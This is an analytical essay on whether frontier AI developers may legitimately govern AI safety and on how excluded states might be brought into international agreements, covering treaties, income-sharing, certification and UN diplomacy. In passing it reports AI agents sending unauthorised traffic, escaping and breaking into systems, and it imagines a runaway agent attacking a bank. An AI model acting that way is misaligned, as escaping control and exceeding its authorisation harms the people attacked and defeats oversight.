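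Companies can't make their rule legitimate by promising to represent the public. Erman and Furendal distinguish between democratic agents, which decide on behalf of people who have authorised them, and agents of democracy, which merely support values such as openness and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI could become agents of democracy but are unlikely to become democratic agents. States sometimes delegate authority to private bodies. The Geneva Conventions, for example, gave the Red Cross a role in monitoring humanitarian law. But states usually choose organisations with moral authority over ones that sell a product, so if they ever delegate the oversight of AI, they are more likely to choose METR than the companies it evaluates.

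### The emergency defence

Defenders of rule by a few developers can argue for it as a doctor could argue for treating an unconscious stranger after a car crash without waiting for consent. The doctor could make four claims, each of which defenders can also make about AI: the patient may die soon, the doctor knows what to do, there is no ambulance, and the alternative is no treatment at all.

1. **There is little time.** In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the comparison for political institutions is Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Over about four years, meanwhile, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.
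2. **The developers know the most.** OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An agency without access to the company's records would probably have taken longer.
3. **No public authority is willing to act.** Congress is deadlocked and President Trump opposes new legislation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives a general explanation: those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and those with the most interest have the least leverage.
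4. **The alternative is no rule at all.** If the developers waited for a mandate, they would race in the meantime.

A government willing to regulate AI could also be a bad government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The concern is reasonable because the president threatened to prosecute developers if they slowed down.

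Buchanan and Keohane allow for such a defence. An institution that fails one or two of their conditions may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct its faults. Amodei adds that pacing would give society more time to deliberate about AI. If so, temporary rule by a few companies would help bring about democratic control.

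### What the critics reply

The doctor in the example didn't cause the crash, but Lovely stresses that Amodei chose to build AI while believing it could lead to human extinction, and that "no one voted for this". A driver who causes a crash should still give first aid, but that doesn't entitle the driver to run the investigation. Similarly, Amodei's choice is no reason for the developers to stop protecting people, but doing so doesn't give them the right to govern AI safety.

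Frontier AI developers are already subject to some public authority. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance worldwide. The European Union can order a dangerous model off its market. Neither law limits how fast developers may advance, so they face public rules on testing and incident reports but almost none on pacing.

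The companies are also partly responsible for the gap in public regulation that they offer to fill. Erman and Furendal point out that OpenAI lobbied European lawmakers during the negotiations on the EU AI Act. A company that helps to weaken public rules can't use their weakness to justify governing in their place. Anthropic has a better claim, because in June Amodei proposed that the American government should have the power to block models it considers too risky.

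Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still opposes letting the company set the pace, mainly because nobody could make it keep its commitments. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. Karpf also expects that if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, they will apply for the engineers' jobs. If the industry's investors pay the evaluators as well as the engineers, the evaluators are no longer independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

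Nuclear inspectors on loan from rival utilities have been strict, so working in the industry doesn't always make people lenient. But a federal regulator backed those inspectors, which supports Karpf's main point. Karpf also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training, which is evidence against that claim. The delay doesn't address Karpf's other complaint, that Anthropic can drop its commitments when they get in the way.

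Austin demands that AI governance be representative, transparent and accountable, and finds that both companies and government fall short. Altman told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening" to get AI's benefits. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The government was hardly more open. The Federal Trade Commission quietly began investigating AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed this the morning after several of them signed the White House Accord. Days later, Trump put Ferguson on the task force that manages relations with those companies. Austin suspects that the administration will tolerate coordination it likes and use antitrust law against companies that coordinate to slow down.

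Austin's three requirements would take time to meet, and Amodei worries that there is little time. A representative body might also be less cautious than the companies, though the polls Austin cites suggest that Americans would be more cautious.

The emergency defence justifies some powers better than others. Anthropic's delay needs little defence, because a developer needs nobody's permission to delay its own model. The developers need much more authority to make Cohere pass their test, to get cloud companies to refuse chips to a newcomer, or to decide how long Australia waits to hear about a break-in. Urgency can justify such powers only until a public body is able to take them over, so the defence does not cover a rule without an expiry date.

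Safeguards that begin as private commitments can later become public rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, including football referees and stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among those it supervised, and legislation later made it binding. A list of well-known safeguards probably leaves out the private promises that led nowhere, so it shows that this transition is possible but not how often it happens.

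### When a safety rule looks like a grab for power

Companies that warn of a danger and then offer to write the rules invite suspicion. How much should that suspicion change a government's view of the danger?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. An honest company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A company that expects to profit from safety rules would warn 90% of the time in both cases. After hearing a warning, the government should put the chance that the danger is real at:

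- 90% if it is sure that the company is honest
- 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, if it thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely
- 50% if it is sure that the company is after profit

A government can reasonably discount a self-interested warning, even if the danger turns out to be real. But at worst the warning provides no evidence, so the government should keep its earlier belief. Someone who concludes that the danger isn't real because the companies would profit from it has lowered their estimate of its probability below 50% without any evidence.

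When Amodei published a plan for regulation in June, The New Republic remarked sarcastically that he had a way to stop "the products that are making him rich" from wiping everyone out. The remark is about his motive, but a reader could easily make the mistake of doubting the danger as well. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

Warnings from people who don't profit from them deserve more weight. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The same month, a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly examined the incident at OpenAI. It concluded that stopping the agents involved gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable ones. The panel doesn't sell models, so even a government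 that completely distrusts Anthropic has a reason to take the danger seriously.

Whether the danger is real, whether Amodei is sincere, and whether Anthropic should set the pace are separate questions. A developer that wants excluded governments to believe in the danger may therefore do best to ask for less power over the response to it.

### Does perceived legitimacy make people comply?

Abiri argues that voluntary compliance and lasting policy depend on people accepting an authority as rightful. The main support comes from *Why People Obey the Law*, by the psychologist Tom Tyler. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s, and about half of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, even after Tyler accounted for fear of punishment. But people don't always report their own offences accurately, and law-abiding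 people may simply think better of the police.

Experiments can deal with the second problem. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly chose some roadside breath tests at which police officers followed a script for explaining the test and treating drivers with respect. Those drivers thought better of the police and said they were more willing to comply. When other researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police did not improve and on some measures fell.

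*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment that is closer to the developers' situation. Students played a prisoner's dilemma in small groups, then voted on whether to penalise players who defected against a cooperator. The penalty made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. Sometimes a computer decided instead, regardless of the vote. Students cooperated more under a penalty their group had chosen than under the same penalty imposed by the computer, even among students who had voted the same way. Having a say seemed to change behaviour by itself, though the students were playing for small sums.

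There is much less evidence about states. Governments that call an institution legitimate often benefit from it, so it is hard to know whether they comply because they consider it legitimate or because they benefit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that legitimacy has a limited effect on compliance, since many governments obeyed the treaty for decades while calling it discriminatory. There seems to be no comparable experiment on rules for AI developers.

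The evidence is therefore moderate for individuals and weak for governments. A belief that the rules are illegitimate probably wouldn't make a country give up models that its hospitals need. That belief is more likely to matter when a government would lose little by refusing to comply and nobody could punish the refusal, for example when it decides whether to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

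## What would give outsiders a reason to accept?

India would lose little by keeping foreign inspectors out of its data centres, so anyone who wants inspectors there has to offer India something in return. The developers and the American government could offer money, votes, information or reliable access to models. Some of these offers would weaken the developers' agreement with each other, and others would strengthen it.

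### Access that nobody can cut off overnight

A notice period could persuade a government that fears being cut off to accept the rules. If its hospitals and tax offices had a year to move to another service, it would lose much less. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from 15 to 5 was enough to make complying worthwhile. A national fallback model would also reduce the loss, but the state would have to pay for it.

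Anthropic can't promise a notice period by itself, because the American government ordered the cut-off in June. The government would have to bind itself, perhaps through a treaty that allowed immediate suspension only for customers who had misused a model. A later president could break the treaty, so the developer could keep a copy of the model in a third country, such as Switzerland, which would run it until the notice expired, although the extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

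Like a threat to withdraw access, the guarantee would help a safety agreement only if it depended on compliance.

### Who outside America would share the income?

VandeHei and Allen compared three plans for sharing the proceeds of AI. Musk's gift of SpaceX shares, worth about $10.5 billion, would go to American children. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay dividends to Americans, as Alaska's fund does for its residents. Of the three, only Anthropic's public benefit fund might spend money abroad, but the pledge, as VandeHei and Allen describe it, doesn't guarantee foreigners any money.

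Altman's plan could even make foreign governments more suspicious. If the US government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would profit when OpenAI beat a Canadian or Korean rival, and it would also help set the safety rules those rivals had to follow.

If Anthropic's fund reached $100 billion and gave away 5% each year, that would be $5 billion, or about 63 cents for each person outside the United States. The money would go further if the fund bought computing power. At the price South Korea expects to pay, $5 billion would buy about 17,000 Vera Rubin chips a year, well over the 10,000 in Korea's whole project. Participants at a November summit in Barbados similarly proposed shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

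A company can stop giving whenever it likes, so a gift is a poor reason to accept lasting rules. A compulsory payment would be more reliable, but its design matters. In the earlier example, where cooperation earns 4 per period, cheating 7 and punishment 2, a developer's discount factor had to be at least 0.60. Suppose that members have to pay 0.5 per period to poorer countries for as long as they keep the agreement. The threshold rises to

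(7 − 3.5) / (7 − 2) = 0.70

because a developer can escape the payment by leaving. If governments instead tax away an eighth of every developer's earnings, whatever it does, the three payoffs fall to 3.5, 6.125 and 1.75, and the threshold stays at 0.60. Income-sharing therefore does less harm to a safety agreement as a tax than as a membership fee.

### Votes, tests and warnings

Three American companies could give foreign governments seats on the board of their Standards Authority. With a vote on reporting rules, Australia could have pressed for a 72-hour deadline instead of waiting twelve weeks. But three foreign members on a board of fifteen would have little influence if the other twelve always voted together.

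The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, offers a better model. India and China stayed out at first, partly because rich countries had produced most of the damaging gases and would now sell the substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the fund's committee, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

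India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century, but it accepted the ozone treaty once it came with money and real voting power. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with non-members, so fear of losing exports may have helped. Replacing a refrigerant is also a much smaller sacrifice than limiting a technology that could decide a war.

Information is easier to share than power. At the Security Council in September, Altman asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that mattered to global security. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of an incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hugging Face's Clem Delangue went further, suggesting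 that companies be required to share the full records of what their agents did.

Warning Australia promptly would have helped it without telling anyone which developer was ahead. Complete records of an agent's actions would reveal more, including tricks that criminals could copy, so developers would probably have to edit them or delay their release. Developers would probably also have to withhold the answers to some shared tests, but a government can learn that a model failed a test of biological knowledge without seeing them.

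### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries. It would check whether a government properly supervises the AI developers on its territory, much as the UN's aviation agency checks how governments supervise airlines. Certified countries could then refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries and refuse imports that relied on those countries' AI.

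This suits governments that value their sovereignty, because their own officials would inspect the data centres. It would also stop a developer from escaping the rules by moving to a lenient country. The weakness is that the United States might decline to be certified. Members would then have to ban goods made with American AI, and few would do so because those goods would soon make up a large share of what they buy.

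Belfield prefers an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly, like the nuclear inspectorate. Its mandate would be to make AI development safe and spread the benefits, so a country that accepted inspections could also expect training and computing power. Under a second treaty, only countries whose AI rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

Most excluded states want those chips and can't make them, so the offer is strong. It would put the least pressure on the United States, the country that matters most, because American developers buy chips designed by an American company. China would gain a great deal by complying if Washington were willing to give up its export controls in exchange.

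### Owning a share of the project

Outsiders could also become part-owners. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members bought shares and received votes and revenue in proportion. The American representative, the company Comsat, began with 61%. Important decisions required either unanimity or a vote at least 12.5 points above the largest member's share, which was initially 73.5%. Comsat could therefore block any decision but needed partners to pass important ones.

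Shares were later based on each country's use of the satellites, and the American share fell. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

An AI project modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, would train frontier models on behalf of all its owners. Developers that merged into it would no longer race each other. But Intelsat started before private companies had built a rival network. Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI would have to give up companies they already own. Because votes would be weighted by investment, a small state such as Barbados would also have almost none.

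Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, which would carry out frontier training at a few very secure sites, alongside the inspection agency and the chip treaty. Belfield argues that it would be safer and more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or by one state. But agreements with adversaries come only in the last of its five phases, so China would be left out of the first four while its rivals pooled their resources. China might respond with a rival project, as the Soviet bloc did with Intersputnik, and the danger would be much greater here because that project could start a new race. Belfield also expects that building the institutions could take decades, which would be too slow to prevent a disaster within the next year or two.

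| | What outsiders get | What they do in return | Effect on the developers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Models they can't lose overnight | Admit inspectors | Helps, if access depends on compliance |
| Shared income | Money or chips | Comply with the rules | Neutral as a tax, harmful as a membership fee |
| Seats and votes | Influence over the rules | Accept decisions they oppose | Slower decisions, but more markets that can punish a cheat |
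| Shared tests and reports | Early warnings | Report their own incidents | Helps, because cheating is easier to find |
| Certified countries | Trade, and control of their own inspections | Supervise local developers | Helps, unless the United States stays out |
| Joint project | Part-ownership | Invest, and give up rival projects | Ends racing inside the project only |
| Allied partnership with inspections and a chip treaty | Chips, plus part-ownership for allies | Accept inspections | Strong among allies, but may provoke China |

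### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed mostly on the less demanding measures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September appeal that 22 leaders signed, is the most ambitious text. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

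The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, where the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips is based. The United States, China, India and Brazil did not sign. The signatories also promised only to explore the idea, so they are not bound to act on it.

#### Washington and Beijing

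Two days later, on 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", as The News International reported.

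China's position was more attractive to excluded states, but it was easier to state than to carry out. Fu wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight but did not offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. Both countries can veto Council decisions, so the Council can't impose a rule on either.

Although the United States objected to global governance, it and China agreed later that week on their channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of their dialogue was also due that month, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*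 (2026) still described it as upcoming.

A hotline between the United States and China could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. It would help a third country only if someone passed the warning on. If a runaway Chinese AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank, China could warn the United States without telling Kenya.

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November included companies as well as states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of testing tools and results. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use.

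The Paris Call asks for outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google, the developer that the others would find hardest to punish, didn't sign.

Cohere's chief executive had accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, but Cohere signed the same declaration as Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments had convened the meeting and included Cohere. The signature is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the declaration requires so little. It fits the idea that Cohere objected more to who was writing the rules than to having rules.

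Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, all missing from both the September appeal and the Paris Call.

#### The United Nations

Only the UN already includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither body can make rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, said the only chance to review their powers would come in 2027 or 2028. Oweke also complained that technology companies call for governments to act together but have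 not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of AI.

At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so almost all of that year will fall under his successor.

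### More members, more vetoes

Adding members to an agreement widens consent and leaves a cheating developer fewer places to hide. It also slows decisions and makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose any member can veto a proposal, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. Suppose also that all members see the results of sensitive tests, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them.

| Members | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance of a leak within a year |
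|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 18% |
| 193 | 0.005% | 86% |

Real governments bargain, so a large group would do better than this at passing rules. It could also drop the veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 members, and its 35-member board makes many decisions by majority vote. But majority voting loses some of the consent that a large membership was meant to bring, because the losers have to follow rules they opposed. The United States is especially unlikely to accept such rules.

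The effect on stability is less discouraging. An agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of developers rises, because each of them can cheat. A vote for Kenya doesn't add a developer. It may add a market that shuts out cheats. If exclusion from members' markets cut a cheating developer's later earnings from 2 to 1 per period, the threshold for cooperation would fall from 0.60 to

(7 − 4) / (7 − 1) = 0.50

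If Moonshot or Mistral were admitted, either could break the agreement from inside. But leaving them out would be no safer if they could overtake its members.

New members also contribute different things. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could help track chips, and India could open its data centres. Choosing members only for their power to enforce rules would leave out most of the world, including countries like Barbados that would add little enforcement. Barbadians face the same dangers without any say, so their country's membership matters for legitimacy.

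### Membership in layers

One partial answer is to let every state join but give members different tasks. All states could receive warnings about incidents and vote on the rules for reporting them. States with large data centres or chip factories would also help with inspections. Only a small team of evaluators would see unreleased models.

If an OpenAI agent escaped again, for example, every affected government would learn within days what it had attacked. Countries hosting its chips would check their records for copies of the agent. The evaluators would examine the model and publish a conclusion that left out anything useful to criminals.

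The objection is that this rebuilds the nuclear hierarchy that India rejected. India could not join the five recognised nuclear powers however well it behaved, but an AI agreement could let more countries into its inner layers over time. Countries should earn a place by accepting duties, such as admitting inspectors and protecting what they find, rather than by owning a frontier developer. Otherwise South Korea would have one more reason to build one, and the agreement would encourage the race it was meant to slow.

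The states in the outer layer could also choose some of the evaluators. A Kenyan expert with full access could then tell Kenya's government whether the inspection was conducted honestly, without revealing how the model worked. Developers would have to trust a few more people with their secrets rather than dozens more governments.

This arrangement would still be unequal, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would own the models and the US government could order them to cut off access. Pakistan might accept a lower status for the sake of safety, but India would probably want a guarantee that it could raise its status later.

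### Does agreement need a crisis first?

Good designs may not matter if the leading powers don't want them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the present political economy of AI makes binding coordination nearly impossible. The United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders its model weights. Smaller countries want access to AI more than they want strict rules, and most regulators have too little money and expertise to check what companies tell them.

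On this view, better summits won't help, and rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher rules for banks. But a crisis doesn't guarantee good rules, and the paper cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. According to the paper, crises produce better results when governments can use existing institutions and experts.

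The paper appeared in March 2026, before the summer's break-ins. Those incidents have helped produce an appeal, a declaration and a hotline, but no binding limit on any developer, so its argument has held up well so far. The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Governments agreed to act before ozone loss caused a disaster, although the discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 had alarmed them.

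A crisis might also make cooperation harder. If an AI system crippled a city's hospitals, the developer's home government might take over the company and classify everything about it. And if the crisis were a permanent loss of control over AI, people might have no chance to learn from it.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing now by drafting treaties, agreeing on ways to shut models down, and giving safety institutes legal powers to use in an emergency. They warn that unprepared states may be "locked out" of whatever follows. That gives excluded states a reason to use Guterres's year even if it produces no treaty. After a serious accident, the United States and China could agree on emergency rules in a weekend, and Kenya and Brazil would have a better chance of getting a vote if they had already drafted their terms.
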